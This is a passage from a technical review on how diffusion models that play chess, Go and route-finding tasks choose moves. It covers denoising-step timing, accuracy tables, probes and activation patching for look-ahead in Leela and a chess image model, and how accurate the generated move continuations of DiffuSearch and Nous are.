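Newman and colleagues then tested whether more denoising would change the route. They took the estimate from partway through a run, added fresh noise and let the model finish it again, five times. The resulting routes differed by at most 25%, compared with 68% for runs that started from different noise. Computing time is therefore better spent on new starts than on refinement. With a budget of 400 network passes, a program that checked early estimates against the maze layout and finished only the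 two best runs solved 55.1% of six-by-six mazes, compared with 43.6% for finishing every run and keeping the two best. On larger mazes, the check worked better at step 10 or 15 than at step 5, so the model seems to take somewhat longer to settle on a route when the problem is harder.

Later denoising steps also failed to correct obvious mistakes. In four mazes, the gift was almost next to the elf but across a lake, and the way around took four or five moves. The model solved these mazes in only 6% of runs, and in most failures the elf walked through the lake. The model reliably draws routes of that length in ordinary mazes, so a process that compared candidate routes would have had a better one available. Four mazes is a small sample, but the failures are hard to reconcile with a search that prunes bad paths.

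Razlighi and colleagues timed the decision in board games and route tasks by reading a move from the clean-output estimate at every denoising step and recording when the leading move stopped changing. They also counted the candidate moves in the first estimate, weighting each by its strength, so that two equally strong moves count as two, and a strong move and a much weaker one together count as little more than one.

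| Model | Candidates in first estimate | Final from the first step | Median noise level when fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, image | 3.7 | 47% | 0.97 |
| Chess, video | 2.8 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Terrain route, image | 3.0 | 80% | 1.00 |
| Terrain route, video | 2.0 | 93% | 1.00 |
| Go, image, with steering | 55.1 | 37% | 0.93 |

In every task they timed, the median was 0.93 or higher. That doesn't mean the first step always decides. In 53% of runs, the chess image model's leading move changed after the first step, which looks like the revision one would expect from a search. But accuracy for the same model falls from 38.0% with one step to 31.4% with 20. The changes therefore turned more right moves into wrong ones than the reverse. (This version trained on one million puzzles, which is why its scores are lower than those of the main model.)

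The video model uses its later denoising steps partly to work out the rest of the sequence of moves. The board after the first move settles before the board after the second in 54% of clips, before the board after the third in 74%, and before the board after the fourth in 90%. The model generates all of these frames at the same time and nothing forces this order, but each later board depends on the moves before it.

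### Accuracy by number of steps

Razlighi and colleagues ran their models with different numbers of denoising steps on every task. A "full" run uses 20 steps for the image model and 30 for the video model. In billiards, the model draws a shot, which counts as a success if it pots the red ball. In the route tasks, the image model marks one move per call, while the video model draws up to eight moves per call.

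| Model | Task | 1 step | 2 | 4 | 8 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Chess | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.9% | – | 57.3% |
| Image | Go | 31.1% | 31.1% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| Image | Connect Four | 76.4% | 76.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| Image | Billiards | 28.0% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| Image | Shortest route | 89.0% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Image | Cheapest route over terrain | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
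| Video | Chess | 61.8% | 61.6% | 61.1% | – | 55.6% |
| Video | Connect Four | 72.0% | 70.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Video | Billiards | 47.9% | 43.9% | 39.6% | 35.4% | 34.6% |
| Video | Shortest route | 83.0% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Video | Cheapest route over terrain | 62.6% | 71.6% | 80.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

For every single decision, one denoising step is best, and two are often about as good. In Go, running all the steps loses a third of the correct moves. It is a little surprising that one step is also best in billiards, because a single step predicts roughly an average of the possible shots, and the average of two good shots could easily be a bad one.

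The drop in score occurs at high noise, where the move is determined. With the total number of steps held constant, the chess image model scored 36.8% when it covered the high-noise range in one large step and 32.4% when it used small steps. The video model scored 47.8% and 42.8%, respectively. A large step keeps the average of all candidate moves, while over small steps the noise determines which candidate remains.

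Razlighi and colleagues sorted chess puzzles by rating, solution length, number of legal moves and number of plausible alternatives, and the model did better on every group with fewer denoising steps. If extra steps helped by searching, hard positions should have gained the most. The researchers say that harder positions gain less from additional steps, but no group gained anything, and hard puzzles lost less than easy ones. That smaller loss is weak evidence for search, because the model solves fewer hard puzzles to begin with, so its accuracy on them has less room to fall.

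N-queens, the puzzle of placing queens on a board so that none attacks another, gives a cleaner measure of difficulty. Razlighi and colleagues built boards with two candidate squares for the next queen, one of which leads to a dead end after zero, one or two further placements. Guessing scores 50%. With one denoising step, the image model scored 71.7%, 62.3% and 48.5% at these depths. With 20 steps, it scored lower at every depth, with 58.5%, 53.6% and 46.6%. If later steps extended the model's lookahead, they should have improved accuracy at the greater depths, where one-step accuracy falls toward chance.

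The chess model that was steered away from losing moves is a partial exception. Its accuracy rose from 38.8% with two denoising steps to 41.5% with four. It then stayed level with more steps, even though steering compares a good move with a losing one at every step, which ordinary denoising does not do.

### Why routes need more steps

Extra denoising steps clearly help the video model with routes, and it needs about eight to match full sampling. With extra steps, the image model's scores barely change on ordinary maps but change more on a special set of 500. On half of these maps, the route with the lowest total weight crosses a band of high-weight terrain, and on the other half it goes around.

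| Model | Cheapest route | 1 step | 4 | 8 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Crosses | 90.8% | 90.4% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Image | Goes around | 67.2% | 71.2% | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| Video | Crosses | 41.2% | 76.4% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Video | Goes around | 19.2% | 55.6% | 58.0% | 60.8% |

The image model's gain of almost 15 points on detour maps may come from settling on one route rather than from search, though it resembles what a search would produce. Whenever the model fails on one of these maps, it has crossed the band, as expected if the many possible detours split their probability in the average. On one map, going around costs 9 and crossing costs 10. The one-step picture marks the move toward the band at a strength of 0.24 and the move around it at 0.08, so the readout crosses. With 20 steps, the model settles on one complete route before it marks the move, and the mark appears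 at full strength on the move around the band.

A search should also have improved accuracy on the maps where crossing is right, but accuracy on those maps fell by almost three points. Full sampling adds up the probability of all detours, which helps when a detour is right and occasionally hurts when crossing is right.

The video model's problem is instead incomplete routes. With one denoising step, its route stops short of the goal on 172 of the 250 detour maps, compared with eight at full sampling. The later steps make the clip coherent, but they hardly change how often the routes that reach the goal are right to cross or go around. Later steps similarly help on N-queens when the image model draws the complete solution at once. The model then does best with 20 steps on half-filled boards and 50 on empty ones, because all the queens have to fit together.

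### Masked models gain from more steps

Extra denoising passes improve the choice of move in masked chess models. Daggupati reports that they raise Nous's accuracy on tactics from 36.8% to 41.5%, with the gain levelling off at about 32 passes. Ye and colleagues found that DiffuSearch also improves with more steps if it keeps the most probable tokens each time, though they call this gain modest compared with that from adding layers. In Countdown arithmetic puzzles, extra steps helped about twice as much with five numbers as with four, which fits the expectation that they help more on harder puzzles.

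The tree search that DiffuSearch beat also stopped improving after about 50 simulations, so leveling off isn't in itself evidence against search. Daggupati attributes the limit in Nous to its horizon of five plies. To rule out size as the cause, Pebblebed trained networks with 55 million and 122 million parameters on the same data for the same number of steps. The smaller network peaked at 51.5% with about 24 passes, and the larger at 47.3% with about 32. But the larger network was undertrained and weaker in general, so the comparison can't show where its limit would be after full training. The comparison also doesn't vary the horizon. The same report lists revising a line, the ability Nous was designed around, among the mechanisms that have no net benefit at Nous's present size.

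DiffuSearch's results differ from those of the image models partly because the two kinds of model pick moves differently. In an image model, a one-step picture shows the most probable move, and full sampling replaces it with a random draw. DiffuSearch draws tokens at random and blanks the improbable ones again, so extra steps give it more chances to draw the most probable move. In the earlier example of three moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a single draw is right 38% of the time. If the program redraws once whenever it gets anything but the top move, it ends up with the top move 75% of the time and accuracy rises to 44%, even though the network's probabilities for the three moves haven't changed. This would also explain why the gain depends on keeping the most probable tokens.

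Nous always takes the most probable token, so its gain must come from somewhere else. It writes a move as three tokens, for the origin, destination and promotion. If it predicts all three in a single pass, they can belong to different moves. With more passes, it can choose the origin before the destination. This benefit comes from the order of the choices, as when filling in an easy Sudoku cell first, and doesn't require look-ahead.

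Training also matters. DiffuSearch's loss gives little weight to fully blank lines, so its first pass is the one it is least trained for, whereas the Connect Four model trained only on pure noise was better at its first step. Output length alone can't explain the difference between masked and image models, because the chess video model draws up to eight plies with all their boards and still picks its best first move after one step.

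The explanation most favorable to look-ahead across steps is that small networks can't do all the necessary computation in one pass. DiffuSearch has eight layers, so 20 passes give it 160 layers in sequence. The image model has 32 layers per pass and may not need more. But extra passes are a poor substitute for layers, since a one-layer DiffuSearch does worse with 20 passes than a one-layer next-move network does with one.

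## Whether future moves are represented inside the network

The image model that Razlighi and colleagues trained makes its best choices when it stops after one denoising step, so any look-ahead happens within a single pass of the network. Researchers have used both probes and activation patching to study such look-ahead in Leela, a chess network that isn't a diffusion model. For diffusion models that play chess, the published evidence comes only from probes.

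### Reading a future move from activations

Suppose a researcher knows a puzzle's solution: the first move, the opponent's *reply* and the player's *follow-up*. The researcher runs the network on the starting position and records the vector of activations $h$ for each square. The simplest probe turns this vector into a probability that the square belongs to the follow-up:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

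Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ over thousands of puzzles, while the network stays fixed. If the probe then correctly predicts the follow-up move in new puzzles, the activations contained information about that move.

A probe may be able to predict later moves even if the network does not look ahead. Many replies are easy to guess because an opponent who loses a piece usually recaptures, and a probe can learn this pattern. If the reply captures on the square where the first move ended, a probe for the reply can also succeed by finding the first move, which the network has to represent to play it. The activations also contain the current board, from which a powerful enough probe could work out the follow-up itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on other inputs, such as a plain description of the board.

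A network may represent its future output without using that representation. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, the probes detected rhyme information at the line break, before the models had written any of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break, in every layer, with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of samples, Qwen3-32B in 1% and Llama-3.1-70B in 2%. The Qwen and Llama models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break.

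### Testing whether the network uses it

Ma and Rui's replacement of activations is an example of activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues applied to chess. In the earlier puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4. Patching needs a second, *corrupted* board that differs in one detail, here on h6, so that the knight move no longer works. The network processes both boards. It then processes the original board again while the researcher overwrites the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted board. Nothing else differs from the first run, so if the knight move becomes less probable, the choice depended on what those activations contained. A probe can't establish this because it only reads activations.

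The effect is the drop in the *log odds* of the right move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A drop of 0.55 lowers the move's probability $p$ from 50% to 37%, and a drop of 1.88 lowers it from 50% to 13%.

If the corrupted board is very different from the original, almost every activation matters, so the test doesn't single out any of them. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also cautions, drawing on earlier work, that results can change with how the effect is measured, and that a large effect shows that a component contributes in one setup, not how the whole algorithm works.

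### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that patterns alone were unlikely to solve. They filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles using a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters, compared with the full network's 109 million. They discarded every puzzle in which the tiny network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. The full network had to give each of the player's moves at least 50%, and the tiny one had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that each puzzle had one fairly forced line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

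A program also used the tiny network to choose the corrupted boards. For each puzzle, it tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that cut the full network's probability for the right move below 10% but lowered the tiny network's log odds by no more than 0.2. From these it chose the change that affected the tiny network's output least. The right move therefore fails on the corrupted board for a reason that a weak player tends to miss.

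Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so one square can be patched at a time. In the early layers, the changed square matters most because it is the only difference in the input. In the last layers, the destination of the first move matters most because the network computes a move's score from its origin and destination squares. In the middle layers, the destination of the follow-up move, h4 in the example, has a notably large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55.

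Jenner and colleagues then investigated how this information reaches the first move. Attention in a transformer is divided among *attention heads*, each of which has a weight for every pair of tokens. When the researchers patched Leela's 360 heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. It did more damage than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero.

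Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the follow-up move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights match the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could determine which squares the rook would attack from its new position. On puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up, blocking the information that the heads for the piece that moves take from the follow-up's destination square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

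Their probe copies the structure of the head in layer 12. It compares the activations $h_t$ on the first move's destination with the activations $h_y$ on every square $y$, using two trained matrices $U$ and $V$, and picks the square with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(y)=(Uh_y)\cdot(Vh_t).$$

A probe applied after layer 12 finds the follow-up move's destination in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a randomly initialized copy of the network. The random copy is an easy baseline to beat because it scrambles the board, so the comparison doesn't show how much a probe could infer from a well-organized description of the current position. The interventions are stronger evidence that the network represents future moves.

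The effects are strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the reply lands on the square where the first move ended, usually because the opponent takes an offered piece. In the other puzzles, all the effects are weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 matters less than the rest of its head.

It is also unclear whether the network stores a planned rook move on h4 or a tactical fact about the square, such as "a rook here would be decisive". *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes features that represent tactical facts, including one that tracks the balance of attack and defense around a pawn on h7. The experiments with the piece heads favor something closer to a move, since the network depends on what the piece would do after arriving. Leela still meets the definition of look-ahead in these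 puzzles, because its choice of move changes when information tied to one specific later move changes.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz extended these tests to the player's third and fourth moves, using the same puzzles and about 2,200 longer ones. The signal was weaker for moves further ahead. For the fourth move, which comes six plies after the first, the probe was only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching had a small effect.

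The effect of a later move depends on the captures before it. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. A player's move had the largest effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move, as after a sacrifice. The effect was smallest when the player moved to the square where the opponent had just moved, as in a recapture. This ordering held for the second and third moves, and the head in layer 12 often followed the same pattern. Leela therefore seems to reuse one mechanism along the line instead of storing a separate rule for each depth. The mechanism isn't universal, though, because this head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a different head in the same layer matters more in other lines. Cruz leaves open whether the behavior is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

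Probes predict the opponent's moves with high accuracy, yet patching the squares of those moves has little effect unless one of the player's own moves uses the same square. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Or removing information about the reply may not harm the first move, because a move doesn't look worse when the opponent's best answer is missing. The second reason affects any patching experiment in a two-player game, because a network could depend on a predicted reply without showing the drop that the test measures.

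To study alternative lines, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move led to a clear reply and follow-up on separate squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the follow-up of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is partly because the probabilities add up to one, so weakening one move strengthens the rest. Still, the result suggests that the follow-ups of both lines contributed to the scores of their own first moves. The head in layer 12 also seemed to handle the two lines separately, with little exchange between them. If Leela scores each line separately and picks the better one, it does a small amount of implicit search. However, the effects were modest, and the four groups of puzzles Cruz plotted had only 36 to 111 examples each.

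### Probes on the image model

Razlighi and colleagues trained probes on a version of their chess image model that had been trained on one million puzzles. The model's training target contains only the first move, so the target does not require it to represent the reply or the follow-up.

The network has 32 blocks. Razlighi and colleagues recorded the output of blocks 8, 16, 24 and 32 at the start of sampling, when the noise level $\sigma$ was 1.00, after four steps ($\sigma = 0.86$) and after ten ($\sigma = 0.60$). Each chess square covers four image tokens, which they averaged into one vector of 4,096 numbers. The probe has the form given above, with the same weights for every square. They trained it on 20,000 puzzles absent from the model's training data, used 1,834 others to choose the block and noise level, and tested only the chosen probe, once, on another 3,679.

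Because moves can share squares, the test for the reply excluded the first move's squares, and the test for the follow-up excluded the squares of both earlier moves. Otherwise, a probe for a recapture could succeed by finding the red mark that the model is drawing. In the knight sacrifice, the reply ends on g6, where the knight landed, so the probe would get credit only for finding the square the pawn came from.

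The probe ranks the remaining squares, and *average precision* scores the ranking. It calculates, at each correct square, the share of squares ranked so far that are correct, then averages these shares. If a move's two squares rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the score is 75%. If they rank second and fourth, the score is 50%.

Four baselines show how well a probe can do without the fine-tuned model's look-ahead. One receives the pieces on the board and the side to move. Another also receives the true first move, because the model's activations presumably contain the move it is about to draw. A third uses the image editor's activations from before it was fine-tuned on chess. The last pairs the chess model's activations with the answers for a different position. It also scored below the chess model.

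| Input to the probe | Reply | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board and true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Image editor before fine-tuning | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Chess image model | 47.8% | 47.1% |

The chess model beats the best baseline by 7.0 points on the reply and 5.7 on the follow-up, each with a 95% interval of about ±1 point. So the fine-tuned network contains information about future moves that the simple probe couldn't get from the board and the first move. But the baseline gets most of the same score without that information. Leela's 92% accuracy isn't comparable because it was measured with a different kind of probe, on forced lines that Leela solves.

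Both future moves are most readable at block 16, halfway through the network. They are already readable in the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise, so the information must come from a single pass over the board. Ten steps later, average precision for the reply is 46.9%, slightly lower than at the start. We would expect precision to rise if look-ahead built up across denoising steps.

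The baselines don't rule out an explanation without look-ahead. Training on a million puzzles may have taught the network which pieces currently attack, defend and block one another, and a probe could use those facts to guess the reply. A probe on the plain board can't detect that a pawn blocks a bishop's line, because it adds up a separate contribution from each piece. Probing the original image editor doesn't control for this either, since that model had learned very little about chess. A stricter baseline would probe a description of the board that lists attacks and blocked lines, or a network trained only to draw legal moves.

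It would also help to score solved and unsolved puzzles separately. This version of the model finds the right first move in fewer than half of the test puzzles, whereas Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved. If the image model is going to choose a different first move, it need not represent the reply in the published solution, so the test may understate what it represents. A higher score on solved puzzles would at least connect the information to the model's choice of move, though the difference could also arise because unsolved positions are more difficult and harder to read.

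### Attention and removed pieces

Razlighi and colleagues also tested which parts of the board their models depend on. They used puzzles where the player can win an enemy piece and mating puzzles, where the player can attack the enemy king, and measured attention from the part of the picture that shows the decision. In the video model, the piece that can be won gets 1.13 times the attention expected by chance, and other enemy pieces get 0.86 times. The area around the enemy king gets 1.00 times in mating puzzles and 0.89 times in the others, while in the model without fine-tuning it gets 1.10 times in both. Attention in the image model is uninformative, because the piece that can be won gets somewhat more than other pieces, but it also did before the model learned chess.

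Attention weights don't show whether a model uses what it attends to, so Razlighi and colleagues also removed pieces from the board. Removing the piece that could be won reduced the strength of the image model's chosen move by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for removing a different enemy piece. For the video model, the reductions were 0.61 and 0.02. The image model therefore depends on the piece that could be won, even though its attention weights don't show this.

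In one puzzle, the model sacrifices a rook on h6, which forces mate in three. Its confidence in this move depends on the queen that gives the later checks and on the bishop and pawn that cover the king's escape squares. When Razlighi and colleagues add a white bishop on c3, the queen can mate immediately on h8, and the model switches to that move. Its confidence then depends mainly on the new bishop, which guards h8, and on a black pawn that blocks the king's only way out.

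These tests are causal, but they change the present board, not a representation of the future. Removing a piece that White could win also removes the reason for taking it, so a model that only recognizes undefended pieces would react the same way. The rook sacrifice is better evidence because the queen and the covering pieces matter on later moves. But those pieces are already on the board, and a learned mating pattern could include all of them without representing any later move. Distinguishing pattern recognition from a representation of future moves requires keeping the board fixed and changing what the network has computed about the follow-up.

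### Patching a denoising model

No one appears to have published such an experiment on a diffusion model that plays a game. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes mechanistic research on masked diffusion models as "still emerging". In the nearest result, Wang and colleagues could make a video model pick a different object by swapping activations in the first denoising step. That object was already visible in the scene, so the swap didn't test look-ahead.

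Much of the Leela design would transfer to the chess image model, because every square has its own image tokens and a single denoising step already gives a readable decision. A version trained on fewer puzzles could serve as the weak network that filters positions and corrupted boards. The experimenter would run the original and corrupted boards from the same noise, replace the original run's block 16 activations on the follow-up move's destination square with those from the corrupted run, and measure how much the tint on the first move's squares fades. The follow-up is a better target than the opponent's reply because patching the opponent's moves had little effect in Leela.

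The choice of layer and controls matters too. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) patched a language model that plays a board game, using 100 pairs of boards that differ in the position of one piece. Given activations from the other board in a pair, the model played that board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the patch. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases, which rules out general disruption as the explanation. But the patch was in layer 25 of 28, so it may have carried over a decision the model had already made. A test of look-ahead has to patch an earlier layer, at a square that the first move doesn't use.

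The image model also receives the board twice, once as clean image tokens beside the noisy ones and once through the prompt encoder. If the experimenter overwrites a square in only one copy, the network may recover the missing information from the other, so finding no effect would prove little.

Using several denoising steps further complicates the test. In the image model, each step passes only the partly denoised picture to the next, so a patch in the first step can affect later steps only through the marks it changes. Later steps read the original board again and could undo those changes. Patching every step would prevent this but wouldn't show which step mattered, so an experimenter would also need to patch single steps. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similar interventions on Sudoku and mazes, at selected steps of a recurrent network, which applies the same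 layers repeatedly.

If look-ahead happens within one pass, patching the first step should immediately change that step's estimate of the clean output. If it builds up across steps, the immediate change should be small and patches in later steps should matter more. In either case, late patches will probably do little once the leading move is fixed, which usually happens at very high noise. A change that grows between the first estimate and the final picture wouldn't prove that look-ahead happens in later steps, because sampling amplifies any small bias toward one move. The experimenter could check for this amplification by tinting the noisy picture by the same amount without patching anything.

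In a masked model such as DiffuSearch, the follow-up move has its own token position. An experimenter could patch the activations there while the token is still blank and see whether the first move changes. Once the program has filled in the token, the patch alone isn't enough, because the network still receives the follow-up move as input.

Patching can only copy in what the network computes on another board. Researchers have gone further with recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes work in which probes decoded such a network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and changing the same representations steered its behavior. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies the channels that hold planned movements and reports that editing them makes the network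 take a different action. An equivalent test on the image model would write a different follow-up move into block 16 and check whether the model draws the first move that sets it up.

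## How accurate the generated continuation is

DiffuSearch, Nous and the video model of Razlighi and colleagues output their future moves, so an engine can check them directly, whereas finding a future move in a network's activations takes a trained probe. The most important move to check is the opponent's reply. If a model sacrifices a knight and its continuation has the opponent reply with a move that loses at once, the continuation justifies the sacrifice only if the opponent has no better move.

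A line can fail because a move breaks the rules or because a board differs from the position that the previous move leads to. Even a legal and consistent line can contain a poor move by either side, and then it doesn't show what would happen against a good opponent.

### Legal moves, correct boards and good moves

Ye and colleagues measured accuracy for the four moves in DiffuSearch's line. In the table, "board" is the share of generated boards that show the result of the previous move, and "best" is the share of moves that Stockfish would also choose.

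| Move in the line | Legal, 10,000 games | Board before it | Best | Legal, 100,000 games | Board before it | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98.4% | given | 41.3% | 99.9% | given | 48.7% |
| Second | 79.3% | 37.2% | 20.7% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 32.5% |
| Third | 50.4% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 19.7% |
| Fourth | 50.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 99.2% | 93.7% | 13.9% |

With the smaller dataset, the first move is almost always legal and the fourth is legal half the time. A random choice among the 1,968 move tokens would be legal about 1.6% of the time, but a model that had learned only which moves are common would also beat that. Many of the illegal moves probably follow from bad boards, since only 51% of the boards before the fourth move are possible chess positions. The first generated board is nearly always a possible position (97.4%) but usually the wrong one, although Ye and colleagues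 describe it as perfect.

Ten times as much data almost eliminates illegal moves and wrong boards, but it improves the quality of the moves much less. The fourth move is best in 13.9% of the lines, so at most 13.9% of them can be best play throughout.

The video model has the same strengths and weaknesses. Razlighi and colleagues tested the version trained on one million puzzles and compared its lines with the published solutions:

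| Ply | Matches the solution | Matches, if all earlier moves do | Board after it exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.7% | – | 99.1% |
| Reply | 20.1% | 40.9% | 98.0% |
| Follow-up | 12.2% | 39.5% | 96.3% |
| Second reply | 2.0% | 17.1% | 93.6% |

A board counts as exact if all 64 squares are correct after a legal move. The score for the second reply may be low because about half of the solutions end with the follow-up. If the model ends its line there when the solution continues, the missing reply counts as wrong.

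According to Daggupati, all of Nous's illegal moves send a piece through an occupied square, and none moves an opponent's piece or captures one of Nous's own. In a generated line, such an error could create an attack that doesn't exist on the real board.

### Good first moves with wrong continuations

These figures cast doubt on the view that DiffuSearch chooses its move by examining the continuation it generates. Trained on 10,000 games, it matches Stockfish's first move almost twice as often as the next-move policy does, although 63% of its first generated boards and 93% of its second ones are wrong. A board counted as wrong can still be useful, because the board string also records castling rights and move counters, and one wrong character presumably makes it a mismatch. But a search would be of little use if it worked from the wrong position most of the time.

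Ye and colleagues also trained a network on lines in which random legal moves replaced Stockfish's later moves. They kept Stockfish's first move and computed the boards correctly. The network couldn't learn from these lines how a good opponent would reply, but it still matched Stockfish's first move 39.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the normal model. Most of DiffuSearch's advantage on this dataset therefore comes from something other than foreseeing good play, probably from learning how moves change the board. A model trained on 100,000 games predicts later moves much more accurately, and those predictions might contribute more, but the experiment used only the smaller dataset.

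The image model shows a similar mismatch on N-queens when it draws all the missing queens at once. On half-filled boards, its best single drawing completes the puzzle 34.7% of the time. If a program keeps only the first queen from each drawing and has the model redraw the rest, the success rate rises to 55.7%. In one example, the first four drawings were all invalid solutions, but each contained a correct next queen.

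### Calculating along an inaccurate line

Daggupati compared the lines Nous generated with the moves played in its games. The generated reply matched the opponent's actual move about 28% of the time. A second measure, the line's consistency, fell from 73% at one ply to 28% at five. The technical report doesn't define consistency, but Pebblebed describes it loosely as how much of the line stays true to the game.

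Predicting the opponent's actual move is different from finding the best reply, because human players and weak bots often play something else. Nous's 28% is poor, but it could not have reached 100%. Go offers a rough comparison. In the games between strong amateurs that Razlighi and colleagues used, the players chose KataGo's preferred move 39.5% of the time, so a perfect imitation of the engine would have predicted fewer than half of their moves.

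The errors matter when a program relies on the generated continuation. Nous has an experimental mode called *chained calculation*, which works several moves ahead along the continuation instead of relying on the engine's first choice. It solved 23% of multistep tactics, while the base engine solved 42%. A five-ply line contains two replies by the opponent. If each had an independent 28% chance of being right, both would be right about 8% of the time. The real figure is probably higher in tactical positions, where replies are often forced, but after any wrong reply, the program calculates the rest of the line from a position that won't occur.

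Daggupati concludes that the accuracy of the line limits Nous's calculation, but the report doesn't test this directly by giving chained calculation the correct replies and checking whether its score recovers. Razlighi and colleagues' experiment with the video model is a partial substitute. They took 1,411 puzzles in which the model had drawn the first move and the reply correctly and had then drawn a follow-up. The follow-up was right 41.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% when they gave the model the actual board after the same two moves and asked for a new prediction. A move drawn as part of a continuation can therefore be less accurate than a new prediction even when everything before it is correct, so correcting the replies might not be enough to fix chained calculation.

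Generated move sequences are more accurate when there is no opponent. On terrain maps, following the video model's full sequence of generated moves finds the optimal route 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% when the model predicts again after every move.

### Why the scaling study gives lower figures

In the same technical report's scaling study, described earlier, reply accuracy was 12% for the network with 55 million parameters and 20% for the one with 122 million, compared with 28% for Nous. Both networks were trained from scratch for the study, while Nous, the engine that plays games, went through several rounds of training. The smaller network is the same size as Nous, so size can't explain its lower accuracy. Daggupati gives no explanation, but the most likely one is less training. The smaller network is also weaker at tactics, solving 29.4% of the multistep problems.

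Daggupati takes the rise from 12% to 20% as a sign that larger models will generate more accurate lines. But better predictions of the reply evidently don't guarantee better first moves, since the larger network, which was undertrained for its size, played worse. It solved 25.4% of the tactics and scored 55% against the weakest Stockfish setting, compared with 81% for the smaller one.

Daggupati used reinforcement learning to reward Nous for reproducing the solutions of tactical puzzles. Its accuracy on the first move rose from 66.6% to 73.6%, but it didn't calculate any deeper. In games, the retrained model starts some sacrifices that it can't follow up.

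### Judging the positions in a line

Even a perfectly accurate line helps in choosing a move only if something can evaluate the position it leads to. In Nous, a critic does this by rating positions from −1 to +1. The original critic's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with Stockfish's and an average error of 0.13. Daggupati tried several ways of using it to rank the candidate moves, including playing the one it rated highest, and all of them made Nous weaker. Using the same critic only to veto bad moves added an estimated 100 to 150 Elo points.

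A small calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose the denoising model's top move has a true value of 0.3, another candidate is worth 0.2, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed. With an average error of 0.13, the critic rates the worse move higher about 33% of the time. More candidates make it more likely that the critic overrates one of them. Under a veto rule, the critic replaces the top move only if it rates another move higher by some margin. With a margin of 0.5, it would replace the better move with the worse one less than 1% of the time. If the top move were a blunder worth 1.0 less than the alternative, the critic would replace it about 98% of the time.

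Retraining reduced the average error to 0.061, which in this example lowers the 33% to 18%. Ranking then began to help, as in the worst-reply test described earlier. Daggupati calls this a threshold. Pebblebed gives an example from move 27 of a real game, in which Nous had a winning position. The old critic chose to move the knight to e3, which gave up the win, while the new one chose the winning queen capture on g5. The comparison involves only two critics and small samples of games, so it shows only roughly where the threshold lies for this engine, and other engines may differ.

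Chained calculation still failed with the better critic. It depends on the reply that Nous generates, whereas ranking by the worst reply searches for the opponent's most damaging move. This difference supports the view that the generated line is the weaker part.

### Replies that make a mistake look good

The video model's replies are less accurate after a wrong first move, when an accurate reply would be most useful. Razlighi and colleagues had Stockfish rank every possible reply on the true board after the model's first move. When that move was correct, the model drew the best reply in 51.4% of cases, and 63.6% of its replies were within two percentage points of the best in win probability. When the first move was wrong, it drew the best reply in 28.6% of cases. The difference remained after they accounted for how forced the positions were.

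They also measured how much better the drawn reply made the position look for the side that had just moved. The average was 3.8 points of win probability after a correct move and 35.9 after a wrong one. Win probability comes from the engine's evaluation $c$, in hundredths of a pawn, through a formula that *Exploring the python-chess module* sets out and that simplifies to

$$W=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

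Lichess uses this scale because losing the equivalent of three pawns is a major blunder in an equal position but almost irrelevant in one that is already won. From an equal position, 3.8 points correspond to about 0.4 pawns and 35.9 points to about 4.9 pawns, nearly the value of a rook.

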